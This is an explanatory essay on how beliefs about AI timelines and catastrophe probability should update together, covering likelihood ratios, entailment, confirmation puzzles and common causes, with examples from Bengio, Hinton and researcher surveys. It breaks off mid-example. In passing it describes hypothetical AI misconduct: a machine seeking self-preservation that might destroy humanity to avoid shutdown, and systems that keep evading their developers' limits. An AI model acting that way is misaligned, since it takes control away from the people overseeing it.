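# When AI risk beliefs should move together: shared evidence, logical entailment and double-counting

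## Three reasons why beliefs about AI risk move together

People who worry about advanced AI, and people who don't, rely on several estimates, including when AI will match human abilities across most mental work and how likely such AI is to lead to disaster. These are different questions, but people often revise their answers to both at about the same time, after the same piece of news. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on probability theory and partly on what the news was.

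A person's credence in a claim is the probability they assign to it. Their timeline is their probability distribution over the date at which human-level AI arrives. Their catastrophe probability, often called p(doom), is their credence that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss. Suppose someone tries ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and comes away with a shorter timeline and a higher catastrophe probability. What could justify the increase in their catastrophe probability?

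Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research on attention contributed to the design of today's language models, described going through something close to this in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its language ability than by its mistakes, and GPT-4, a stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to him clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He had once thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Over the same winter and spring, he came to think that catastrophic outcomes were possible within a few years, though he attached no number to them.

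Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, also changed his mind, telling MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He now thought that machines were very close to surpassing people in intelligence, and he asked how humanity would survive that. He went from the timing to the danger without stating any step between them.

The two beliefs could have changed together for three reasons. The new belief about the date may be a reason to expect more danger, by strict logic or by ordinary inference. The chatbot may be evidence about both the date and the danger. Or neither may be true, and a general mood or a group's settled position changed both beliefs.

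### The claims involved

Four claims recur in these arguments, and people slide between them easily.

The arrival date is when human-level AI first exists. An opinion about it is a spread of probabilities over possible years. Bengio, for example, puts 90% probability on 5 to 20 years. In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Bengio (2023) described the timing more loosely as within two decades and possibly within a few years.

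Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Its difficulty is a matter of degree, so forecasters need a more definite claim to assign a probability to, such as the claim that the methods available when human-level AI arrives will succeed in aligning it.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. In the Live Science interview *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don’t regulate AI*, Bengio describes one version, in which a machine far more capable than people has the objective of preserving itself and might try to destroy humanity so that nobody could turn it off.

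Catastrophe, as defined above, overlaps with loss of control, but either could happen without the other. People could use a perfectly obedient system to do enormous harm, and a system that escaped control might not cause permanent ruin. Bengio's essay lists carelessness and malicious intent alongside loss of control as routes to disaster. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further and combines four separate probabilities in a formula for the risk of catastrophe.

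### Credence, odds and the likelihood ratio

Most Bayesians agree that credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person with credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If this person pays $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for the matching bet on its negation, they spend $105 and collect $100 whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Some doubt that an argument about losing money can settle what anyone should believe, and argue for the same rules from accuracy instead.

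One of those rules concerns conditional probability. The probability of a claim H given some fact E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American deaths in the year 2000. A randomly chosen American had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. For someone 75 or older, the chance was 8.2%. The order of the two claims matters, because the probability that someone who died that year was 75 or older was 57%.

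When a person learns E and nothing else, the usual Bayesian rule is conditionalization. They set their credence to zero in every possibility that E rules out and scale up their other credences by a common factor. Their new credence in H then equals their old conditional probability of H given E. If that is higher than their old credence in H, E supports H.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 40% is odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. To update, multiply:

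posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Suppose a person gives 40% credence to human-level AI arriving within 20 years, and then uses ChatGPT. They think a chatbot this fluent had a 60% chance of existing by now if human-level AI will arrive within 20 years, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying their prior odds (before using ChatGPT) of 2 to 3 by 3 gives posterior odds (after using it) of 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, which is a credence of about 67%.

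A credence can stay low even after evidence with a large likelihood ratio. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a medical condition that one person in 15,000 has. A certain sign appears in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 10. Someone who shows the sign still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the condition.

A likelihood ratio also applies to only one observation and one claim. The same person might reasonably give ChatGPT a ratio of 3 for early arrival and a ratio of 1, which leaves the belief unchanged, for the claim that alignment is hard. Nobody has measured either ratio. Doctors can count patients, but Bengio points out that we have no past experience with machines more capable than people from which to draw statistics. The ratios in arguments about AI are therefore judgements, and writing them down mainly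 helps two people see where they differ.

### From the date to the danger

Logical entailment only weakly constrains how beliefs about AI risk move together. A person's credence that human-level AI causes a catastrophe before 2040 cannot exceed their credence that human-level AI exists before 2040. A shorter timeline raises that limit, which allows a higher probability of catastrophe but doesn't require one.

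Ordinary inference can do more. Let the person with the 40% credence also believe that catastrophe has a 10% chance if human-level AI arrives within 20 years and a 4% chance otherwise, since a later arrival leaves more time to work on alignment. Their catastrophe probability is the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each case is:

before ChatGPT: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 4% = 6.4%

after ChatGPT: 0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 4% = 8%

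So this person should raise their probability of catastrophe from 6.4% to 8%, and no further, if ChatGPT gave them evidence only about when AI will arrive. The increase depends on the gap between the 10% and the 4%. Someone who thinks AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives should shorten their timeline without changing their probability of catastrophe, while someone who thinks an early arrival is safer should lower that probability.

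Bengio's earlier views had a gap of this kind. He had expected society to get large benefits from AI well before it reached human level. He had also supposed that human-level AI would look quite different from current methods, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. Both beliefs depended on human-level AI being far off, so a timeline of 5 to 20 years weakened them.

People do not always notice such connections when they first become relevant. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) sorts the ties among a person's opinions into logical, psychological and social, and ranks logical ties as the least important in practice. Nobody can consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a better budget balance, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services tended to be keener than others on cutting taxes. Converse also describes an experiment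 in which McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students, without mentioning that they were connected. A week later the students answered the same questions with measurably less inconsistency, simply because they had met the ideas close together.

Something similar may have happened to people who never considered their timeline and their probability of catastrophe together until a chatbot prompted them to. Bengio had read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but thought it concerned the distant future. Part of his change in 2023 seems to have come from applying an argument he already knew to a shorter timeline.

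### One observation, two claims

Other parts of Bengio's account bear directly on misuse and loss of control, and would matter even to someone whose timeline had not changed. He noticed that prompting and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could turn an innocuous model into one that serves malicious ends, at almost no cost and with less technical skill than before. He also noticed from AutoGPT, a program that sets a language model to work on goals over the Internet, how cheaply someone could turn a dialogue system into an agent.

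Two beliefs sometimes move together because both depend on the same underlying fact. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of shortages of computing power or basic limits in the present approach, either of which would delay human-level AI and also lengthen the step from there to superhuman AI. Someone who learns that computing power is plentiful therefore has reason to shorten both estimates, without deriving one from the other.

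Two credences can change around the same time simply because a person learned two separate things. Some of what Bengio came to believe in those months did not come from the chatbot. His conclusion that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable came from reading about AI safety. His new timeline came partly from more than two years of his own work on a training method that might supply the missing deliberate reasoning.

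A person's timeline can also change while their probability of catastrophe stays the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued for years before ChatGPT that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they write that recent progress informs their views but that neither ChatGPT nor any earlier language model sparked their worry. Someone who already had a high probability of catastrophe on general grounds may have had little reason to revise it after seeing ChatGPT, even if they revised their timeline.

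### Mood and group position

The third reason is that a person's answers may share a source that has no bearing on whether they are true. In *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suspects that many people in AI safety start with a general feeling about how bleak the future is and base their answers to particular questions on it, though he admits he has no good evidence for this.

In Converse's social explanation, very few people put a belief system together. The rest receive it as a package, and can easily learn which beliefs go together without learning why. He expected that most Americans of his day had absorbed the idea that communists are atheists, but that few could have explained the connection. A newcomer to AI risk in 2023 could have picked up short timelines and a high p(doom) the same way.

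Philosophers disagree about how suspicious such packages are when they cover orthogonal questions, such as abortion and the minimum wage. Hedden's *The Rational Partisan* defines beliefs as orthogonal when they are probabilistically independent given the evidence that bears directly on them. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* argues that partisans who trust their own side on many orthogonal questions must suppose that the other side reliably gets them wrong, and that it is hard to find a plausible psychological explanation for that. Hedden replies with a model in which independent-minded people are each a little better than chance on every question, like people tossing coins biased towards heads, where heads is a correct answer. The most common single sequence is all heads, so these people cluster around the truth, while rival clusters form among the followers of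 some opinion leader. In this model, being in a cluster is mildly good news about the accuracy of one's beliefs.

Neither argument fully applies to AI. Timelines and the probability of catastrophe are not orthogonal for anyone with a gap like the 10% and 4% above, so finding short timelines and high catastrophe probabilities together is weak evidence of groupthink. Hedden's reassurance requires people to reach their answers independently, which is doubtful for researchers who read the same essays and try the same chatbot.

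A correlation between two beliefs across people is also weak evidence that changing one belief would change the other in any one person. Coppock and Green (2022) ran survey experiments with samples of the public and of political elites. Even among respondents whose attitudes were correlated, changing one attitude did not necessarily change the related ones. A further experiment suggested that elites may still keep their opinions consistent because others are more likely to chide them for inconsistency. A survey in which the same people report short timelines and high catastrophe probabilities therefore does not establish whether a change in one would change the other.

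Introspection is not much more reliable. Bengio, who explains his reasons more fully than most, thinks cognitive biases most likely still affect his own thinking.

### Why the difference matters

Suppose Ruth and Tom both start with the figures used above: 40% for human-level AI within 20 years and 6.4% for catastrophe. Both try ChatGPT, and both then report 67% and 12%.

The chatbot's fluency shortened Ruth's timeline, which by itself would raise her total probability of catastrophe to 8%. She also saw how easily anyone could turn such a system into an agent, so she raised her probability of catastrophe given an early arrival from 10% to 16%. She left the figure for a later arrival at 4% because she expects defences to have caught up by then. Her new total is 0.67 × 16% + 0.33 × 4%, which is 12%.

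Tom also raised his credence to 8% because his timeline had shortened. Then he thought again about the chatbot's fluency, found it alarming, and added another four points. But the 8% already included that evidence, because the fluency had shortened his timeline. This is double-counting, which means letting one observation change a credence more than its likelihood ratio allows.

Ruth should keep her 12% and Tom should go back to 8%. Their published numbers are identical, so nobody could tell from a survey which of them had made the mistake. Someone would have to ask what each of them learned and which conditional probability it changed. The difference might also become visible later. If agents built on chatbots proved useless, Ruth would have a reason to return to 8% while keeping her timeline, but Tom would still have to find his own error, because his extra four points don't depend on any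 news about agents.

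## What entailment requires and what it does not

One claim entails another when the second must be true if the first is. Human-level AI by 2030 entails human-level AI by 2040. A catastrophe that human-level AI causes before 2040 entails that such AI arrived before 2040. Every way for the first claim to be true is then also a way for the second to be true, so a coherent person gives the second claim at least as much credence. With H1 for the first claim and H2 for the second:

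if H1 entails H2, then Pr(H1) ≤ Pr(H2)

The rule holds before and after any observation, because no observation can make it possible for H1 to be true while H2 is false.

Someone who breaks the rule is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a person gives an 8% probability to a catastrophe from human-level AI before 2040 but only 5% to human-level AI arriving before 2040. They should be willing to pay $8 for a bet that returns $100 if the catastrophe happens, and to accept $5 for a bet on which they must pay out $100 if human-level AI arrives. Together, the two bets leave them $3 down at the start. If the catastrophe happens, the two payouts cancel, and if human-level AI doesn't arrive, neither bet pays, so they lose $3 in both cases. If human-level AI arrives without a catastrophe, they owe another $100 and lose $103 in total.

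Whether one probability limits another depends on the exact wording of the claims. A person can consistently give 20% to AI ever causing a catastrophe and 10% to human-level AI before 2040, because the catastrophe could come after 2040. The probability of human-level AI by a given date also doesn't limit the probability of an AI catastrophe by that date, since someone might cause one by misusing a weaker system. People often quote p(doom) without a date, and nobody can check such a figure against a timeline until they supply one.

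### An apparent breach among AI researchers

Forecasts from AI researchers seem to break the rule by a wide margin. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence), and when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers (full automation of labour). If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, high-level machine intelligence entails that full automation is possible. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation only by 2116.

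The 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) showed the same pattern. Respondents gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years, although the paper called the question "logically similar" to the one about tasks. According to Grace and colleagues, the gap between the two forecasts exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

The people who ran the survey do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations. The two questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question came after a series of questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when they would be feasible.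 And the 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations need not have come from the same people, so the gap doesn't prove that any one respondent held both views.

Averaging alone can't explain the violation, because if everyone's distribution obeyed the rule, the average would too. Either the two groups differed a great deal, or many respondents read the questions in a way that meant one didn't entail the other, or many would have given incoherent answers if asked both questions.

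### The premise between short timelines and high risk

"Short timelines, so high risk" can sound as if the second half follows from the first. But arrival doesn't entail catastrophe; the entailment runs from catastrophe to arrival. With A for human-level AI arriving before 2040 and C for its causing a catastrophe before 2040:

Pr(C) = Pr(A) × Pr(C | A)

A person who gives 50% to arrival and 10% to catastrophe given arrival should give 5% to catastrophe. If their credence in arrival rises to 80% and the 10% stays the same, their credence in catastrophe should rise to 8%. If they also come to think that an early arrival would be safer, and lower the 10% to 5%, it should fall to 4%. Entailment requires only that their credence in catastrophe be no higher than the 80% they give to arrival.

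So the argument needs a further premise, such as "if human-level AI arrives soon, nobody will have learned to control it in time". People can reasonably deny this if, for instance, they expect early systems to resemble today's language models and to be easier to study than whatever would replace them. Grace and colleagues found AI researchers divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, which is close to a disagreement about this premise.

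If the probability of catastrophe stays at 5% while the probability of arrival rises to 80%, the implied risk given arrival drops from 10% to 6.25%. Someone who shortens their timeline but keeps the same probability of catastrophe before 2040 has therefore become more optimistic, perhaps without meaning to, about what happens when AI arrives.

In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel (1945) considered a general version of the step from arrival to catastrophe. He called it the converse consequence condition, which says that whatever supports a claim also supports any stronger claim that entails it. He rejected it because, together with two other principles he accepted, it makes everything support everything. For example, the report that a certain bird is a raven supports the claim that it is a raven. By the converse condition, the report would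 also support the stronger claim "it is a raven, and Hooke's law holds", and from there it would support Hooke's law, which is about springs.

Roche and Shogenji give a shorter counterexample in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Someone draws a card and learns that it is a heart. This raises the probability that the card is red from 50% to 100%. "It is a diamond" entails "it is red", but the probability of a diamond falls from 25% to zero. Likewise, evidence for human-level AI by 2040 could be evidence against a catastrophe by 2040 if it suggests that the AI will be a safe kind.

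### Evidence for a claim and against its consequence

The opposite step looks much safer. A catastrophe from human-level AI before 2040 can't happen unless human-level AI arrives before 2040, so an observation that supports the catastrophe seems to support the arrival too. Hempel endorsed this step in his special consequence condition, which states that an observation that confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis entails. He reasoned that a consequence only asserts all or part of what the hypothesis already asserted.

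Rudolf Carnap, who worked on the same problem, noticed that "confirms" can mean two things. As Yablo and Fitelson, in *When Confirmation Transmits*, set them out:

- E confirms H in the sense of firmness if Pr(H | E) is above some threshold of at least one half.
- E confirms H in the sense of increase in firmness if Pr(H | E) is greater than Pr(H).

The second sense is the relation called support so far. The medical sign in the earlier example supported the diagnosis without making it firm.

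Hempel's condition is correct for firmness. If H1 entails H2, then Pr(H2 | E) ≥ Pr(H1 | E), so if Pr(H1 | E) is above the threshold, Pr(H2 | E) is too. The condition fails for support. According to *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, Carnap thought that Hempel had firmness in mind when he wrote the condition, and a counterexample for support goes back to Carnap's work in 1950.

Yablo and Fitelson give a counterexample. You draw a card from a standard deck and learn that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. The ace of spades is an ace, but the probability of an ace stays at 1/13, because learning the colour also rules out the two red aces.

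Evidence can support a claim while lowering the probability of something the claim entails. In a well-known example from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen. The sight supports "this is a zebra", which entails "this is not a mule cleverly disguised as a zebra". But Roche and Shogenji point out that if the disguise guarantees this appearance, seeing it must raise the probability of a disguised mule. The new probability is the old one divided by the probability of the appearance, which is below one. The visitor should still be confident that the animal isn't a disguised mule, but slightly less confident than before looking.

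*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives probabilities for a case of the same kind. A table looks red. It may be red (a prior of 1/2), white under a red light (1/6) or white under a white light (1/3). The table's appearance rules out only the last possibility. The probability of "the table is red" rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while the probability of "this isn't a white table under a red light", which it entails, falls from 0.833 to 0.75. The appearance fits the two remaining possibilities equally well, so their odds stay at 3 to 1, and both become more probable once the third is ruled out.

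A hypothesis can become much more probable while something it entails becomes much less probable. Yablo and Fitelson construct a case in which H1 rises from 1% to 50% while H2, which H1 entails, falls from 99% to 50%. The shifts could not be much larger, because H1 must still end up no more probable than H2.

Evidence for a generalization may not support every instance of it. Hempel's special consequence condition would guarantee that it does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) discusses this as another attraction of the condition, since evidence for "all swans are white" ought to be evidence that the next swan will be white. But suppose you learn that one company's revenue grew, and you know nothing about its industry. This supports "every company in the industry grew", because a boom would explain it. It may still be evidence against growth at a particular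 competitor, because the first company could have taken that competitor's customers.

Arguments about AI often fit the ace-of-spades pattern, because people treat a whole account of the future as one hypothesis. Suppose someone gives 40% to "human-level AI arrives within 20 years" and 30% to "the methods available at the time fail to align it". They think the two are independent, so they give the whole account 12%. After trying ChatGPT, they raise the first part to 67%, as in the earlier example, and the whole account rises to 20%. The account entails that the methods fail, but their credence that the methods fail should stay at 30%, because trying ChatGPT gave them no evidence about that.

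It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the pessimists' claim about alignment has become more credible because ChatGPT bore out their account. Philosophers call this indirect confirmation, in which people treat evidence for one consequence of a theory as support for the theory and, in turn, for its other consequences. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) argues that this inference is unsound. The evidence could support the alignment claim if, for instance, that claim were correlated with the part of the account that the evidence directly supports, but someone would have to argue for the correlation.

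### More danger and a later arrival

The same thing can happen with catastrophe and arrival. Suppose a person starts with 5% for a catastrophe from human-level AI before 2040, 45% for arrival without catastrophe, and 50% for no arrival. Now suppose the most capable AI systems keep evading the limits their developers set, and every fix makes them much less useful. How should this affect the person's probabilities?

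They might judge that such trouble has a 60% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is on the way. If AI is going to arrive safely, somebody must find a good method of control, and they put the chance of seeing this trouble at only 20%. If AI isn't going to arrive by 2040, the chance is 40%, since systems that nobody can rely on are one way for progress to stall. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives:

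| Possibility before 2040 | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from human-level AI | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.094 |
| Arrival without catastrophe | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.281 |
| No arrival | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.32 | 1.000 |

The probability of catastrophe has risen from 0.05 to 0.094, while the probability of arrival, the sum of the first two rows, has fallen from 0.50 to 0.375. The person should be almost twice as worried about a catastrophe before 2040, but should also expect human-level AI later than they did. The bound still holds, since 0.094 is well below 0.375. Their risk of catastrophe given arrival has risen from 10% to 25%.

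Yablo and Fitelson have a theorem that gives the exact relation. Whenever H1 entails H2:

change in H2 = change in H1 − change in "if H2, then H1"

The proof is short when put in terms of this example. Arrival happens either with a catastrophe or without one, so Pr(A) = Pr(C) + Pr(A without C). The statement "if A, then C" is false in only one situation, namely A without C. So Pr(A without C) is 1 minus Pr(if A, then C), and substituting gives:

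Pr(A) = Pr(C) + 1 − Pr(if A, then C)

This equation holds before and after the evidence arrives. Subtracting the earlier version from the later one cancels the 1 and leaves the theorem. The argument works for any pair of claims in which one entails the other, not just claims about AI.

We can check this against the table. "If A, then C" is true when there is no arrival or when there is a catastrophe. Its probability was 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and is now 0.625 + 0.094 = 0.719, a rise of 0.169. The probability of catastrophe rose by 0.044, so the probability of arrival should have changed by 0.044 − 0.169 = −0.125. It did, falling from 0.50 to 0.375.

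Logicians count "if A, then C" as true whenever A is false, so most of the 0.55 came from the possibility that AI doesn't arrive. The 0.55 is therefore different from the probability of catastrophe given arrival, which started at 10%.

By the theorem, support for H1 carries over to H2 exactly when the evidence raises H1 by more than it raises "if H2, then H1". The comparison has to be in percentage points. Yablo and Fitelson found that the same test with likelihood ratios can pass cases where H2 gets no support and fail cases where it does. For catastrophe and arrival, the test is whether credence in a safe arrival fell by more than credence in catastrophe rose. If it did, arrival has become less likely.

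### When the consequence has to rise

Sometimes the entailment does force the second credence up. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen called the relevant requirement the dragging condition: the new credence in H1 must be higher than the old credence in H2. The proof needs only the bound:

Pr(H2) < Pr(H1 | E) ≤ Pr(H2 | E)

The first inequality is the dragging condition and the second is the bound after the evidence. Together they imply that H2 has risen.

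Suppose a person assigns a 20% probability to human-level AI by 2030 and 35% to it by 2040. If a breakthrough raises the first figure to 45%, the second must rise to at least 45%. If it raises the first only to 30%, the entailment doesn't require any change in the second, though other considerations probably will.

Even the probabilities of AI arriving by two different dates can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone gives 20% to advanced AI arriving by 2030, 30% to it arriving between 2030 and 2040, and 50% to it arriving later or never. They then learn that AI companies are spending enormous sums on computing power and will run out of money around 2030. They might reasonably change these figures to 25%, 15% and 60%, because the spending will either produce advanced AI or be followed by a long wait. The probability of arrival by 2030 has risen from 20% to 25%, while the probability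 of arrival by 2040 has fallen from 50% to 40%.

Dragging rarely applies to catastrophe and arrival, because the new credence in catastrophe would have to exceed the old credence in arrival, and most people think arrival is much more likely. In the table, the new credence in catastrophe is 0.094, well below the old credence in arrival of 0.50. Checking for dragging is more useful with nearby dates, where the two credences start close together.

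A consequence can also become more probable when the dragging condition fails. In an example of Kotzen's that Roche and Shogenji discuss, you are 20% confident that the butler committed a crime and 90% confident that someone on the mansion's staff did. New evidence raises the butler's probability to 30%, which is still below 90%, so the condition fails. Your original figures imply that if the butler is innocent, there is a 7/8 chance that another member of staff is guilty. (Roche and Shogenji print 7/9, but 0.7 divided by 0.8 is 7/8.) If the butler's guilt or innocence screens off the evidence from the question of whether someone on the staff did it, the 7/8 does not change, and your credence that someone on the staff did it rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 7/8, or about 91%.

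Roche and Shogenji prefer this kind of test to dragging because it is easier to apply. Dragging requires numerical estimates for two different claims, while this test only requires asking whether the evidence would count against H2 if you already knew that H1 was false. In the case of the unruly AI systems it would, because if no catastrophe happens, the trouble is evidence for non-arrival over safe arrival.

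### Noticing an entailment

All these changes began with an observation about the world. A person may also have to revise their credences just because they notice a connection they had missed, as the students in McGuire's experiment did.

The person who gave 8% to catastrophe and 5% to arrival would leave minus 3% for a safe arrival, so at least one figure has to change. They could raise arrival to at least 8%, cut catastrophe to 5% or less, or adjust both. The entailment alone doesn't determine which, so they have to decide which figure they had better reasons for. The same problem applies to the AI researchers' forecasts. If the gap between tasks and occupations is a mistake, the definitions don't show whether 2047 is too early or 2116 is too late.

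Standard Bayesian theory doesn't describe this kind of learning well. Its rules give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent person would have had nothing to notice. Philosophers have studied the difficulty mostly through the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour made famous in 1980. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure, and this counted strongly in its favour. But on the usual definition, evidence E supports a hypothesis H only if Pr(H | E) is greater than Pr(H). Once someone is certain of E, Pr(E) is 1 and the two are equal, so a fact that everyone already knows can't support any hypothesis.

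One reply is that Einstein did learn something new when he found that his theory entailed the known shift. Daniel Garber offered a formal model of this reply in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the discovery was informative because Einstein derived the figure without adding special assumptions to get it. If he had been free to adjust the theory until it fitted, he could have been almost sure of success in advance, and succeeding would have meant little.

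Critics have doubted whether Garber's way of assigning probabilities to logical facts is well behaved. John Earman objected that it also addresses a different question, because physicists took Mercury's orbit itself to support the theory, whereas Garber attributes the support to a discovery about logic. Others, including Colin Howson, ask instead what credence a person would have had in the theory if they hadn't known about the orbit. This approach treats the orbit as the evidence, as physicists did, though it can be hard to say what anyone would have believed without knowing about it.

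Someone might work out in 2023 that an old argument about AI risk entails a fact they already knew about language models. They would be in a similar position to Einstein, and may be right to take the argument more seriously even though they have observed nothing new. How much more seriously depends on whether the argument entails the fact by itself or only with assumptions that somebody added afterwards to make it fit.

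Noticing a missed connection between beliefs can change a probability a lot. Imagine a person who has always put the probability of catastrophe before 2040 at 3%. A friend asks how likely AI is to arrive by then, and they say 50%. Asked how likely catastrophe is if it does arrive, they say 20%. Together, these answers imply 10%. If they stand by both after thinking it over, they should more than triple their probability of catastrophe, despite having learned nothing new about AI. They can make this correction only once, and if it coincides with a chatbot's release, other people will probably attribute it to the release.

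## When one observation bears on two beliefs

Two claims can become more probable together even if neither entails the other. The mercury in a barometer often drops before a storm because falling atmospheric pressure causes both. The barometer has no effect on the weather, and the drop doesn't logically entail a storm. Short timelines and pessimism about alignment may be connected in the same way, through some fact about AI that affects both.

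### Common causes and screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach worked out the probability theory for such cases in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a version of his principle in which, if two events happen together more often than chance would produce, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause.

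A common cause, in Reichenbach's sense, also has to account for the whole correlation. Once someone knows whether the cause occurred, learning about one event should make no difference to their credence in the other. The cause then screens off the two events from each other. With C for the cause and A and B for the events:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same must be true with "not C" in place of C. Statisticians call this relation conditional independence.

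Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together. In the encyclopedia's version, their food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on those nights and a 10% chance on other nights, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 3% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Someone who hears that the leading man is ill should therefore raise their credence that the leading lady is ill from 17% to about 43%. Someone who already knows that the food was tainted should stay at 80%, whatever they hear about the leading man.

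Reichenbach also derived the size of the correlation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, put his formula into modern notation:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

For the actors this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.044, the gap between 7.3% and 2.9%. If C made no difference to one of the events, or if everyone already knew whether C had occurred, the right-hand side would be zero and the events would be uncorrelated.

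### A small network of beliefs about AI

Suppose Helen is thinking about three claims:

- S: scaling current methods reaches human-level AI. (Scaling means building larger models with more data and computing power.)
- T: human-level AI arrives by 2035.
- D: nobody solves alignment in time.

She gives S a credence of 0.4. If S is true, she gives T 0.7, because companies would only have to keep building bigger systems. If S is false, she gives it 0.2. She gives D 0.5 if S is true, because the first human-level systems would then be enormous neural networks that nobody understands well, and 0.3 if S is false, because whatever replaced those networks might be easier to understand. All these numbers are illustrative. They imply:

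P(T) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

P(D) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38

Now a company releases a model built in the same way as its last one, only much larger, and the new model does many things that the old one couldn't. Helen thinks this observation, E, was three times as likely if S is true as if S is false. In a diagram of her beliefs, the only arrows run from S to E, T and D, so E can affect her credence in T and D only by changing her credence in S.

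Her odds on S go from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.67. Using that in place of 0.4 gives:

P(T | E) = 0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.53

P(D | E) = 0.67 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.43

| Claim | Before E | After E | If S is true | If S is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T: arrival by 2035 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| D: alignment not solved in time | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Both T and D | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

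Helen is right to make both changes because she learned something about S, which bears on both T and D. She didn't infer one from the other. Neither entails the other, since AI could arrive by 2035 with alignment solved, or in 2060 with alignment still unsolved.

E is weaker evidence for T and D than for S. On Helen's figures, its likelihood ratio is 3 for S, about 1.7 for T and about 1.25 for D. T and D are only loosely related to S, and D more loosely than T, so her credence in D rises by two percentage points for every five-point rise in her credence in T.

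Her figures also limit how much this kind of evidence can raise her credence in D, which would reach only 0.50 even if a series of impressive models made her certain of S. If it reaches 0.60 after she tries a chatbot, she has either learned something about alignment unrelated to scaling or made a mistake.

Someone else could accept the same arrows and move D the other way. Bengio's earlier worry about unfamiliar methods, for instance, would make scaling good news for alignment, because researchers could practise on today's models. If Helen swapped her two figures for D, giving it 0.3 if S is true and 0.5 if S is false, E would lower D from 0.42 to 0.37 while still raising T to 0.53. So two people can coherently agree about what a new model implies for timelines and disagree about whether it is good or bad news for alignment.

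### Supposing that S were settled

Helen can check whether T and D are connected only through S. She supposes first that S is true and then that S is false, and in each case considers whether learning T would change her credence in D.

In her case it wouldn't. Whether or not AI arrived by 2035, she would give D 0.5 if she knew that S was true and 0.3 if she knew that S was false. While S is uncertain, learning T would raise D from 0.38 to 0.44, but only because an early arrival would be evidence that scaling had worked.

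Peter believes in a direct link as well. He thinks that an early arrival would leave researchers fewer years to work on alignment. His credences in D are:

| | AI arrives by 2035 | AI doesn't arrive by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| S is true | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| S is false | 0.46 | 0.26 |

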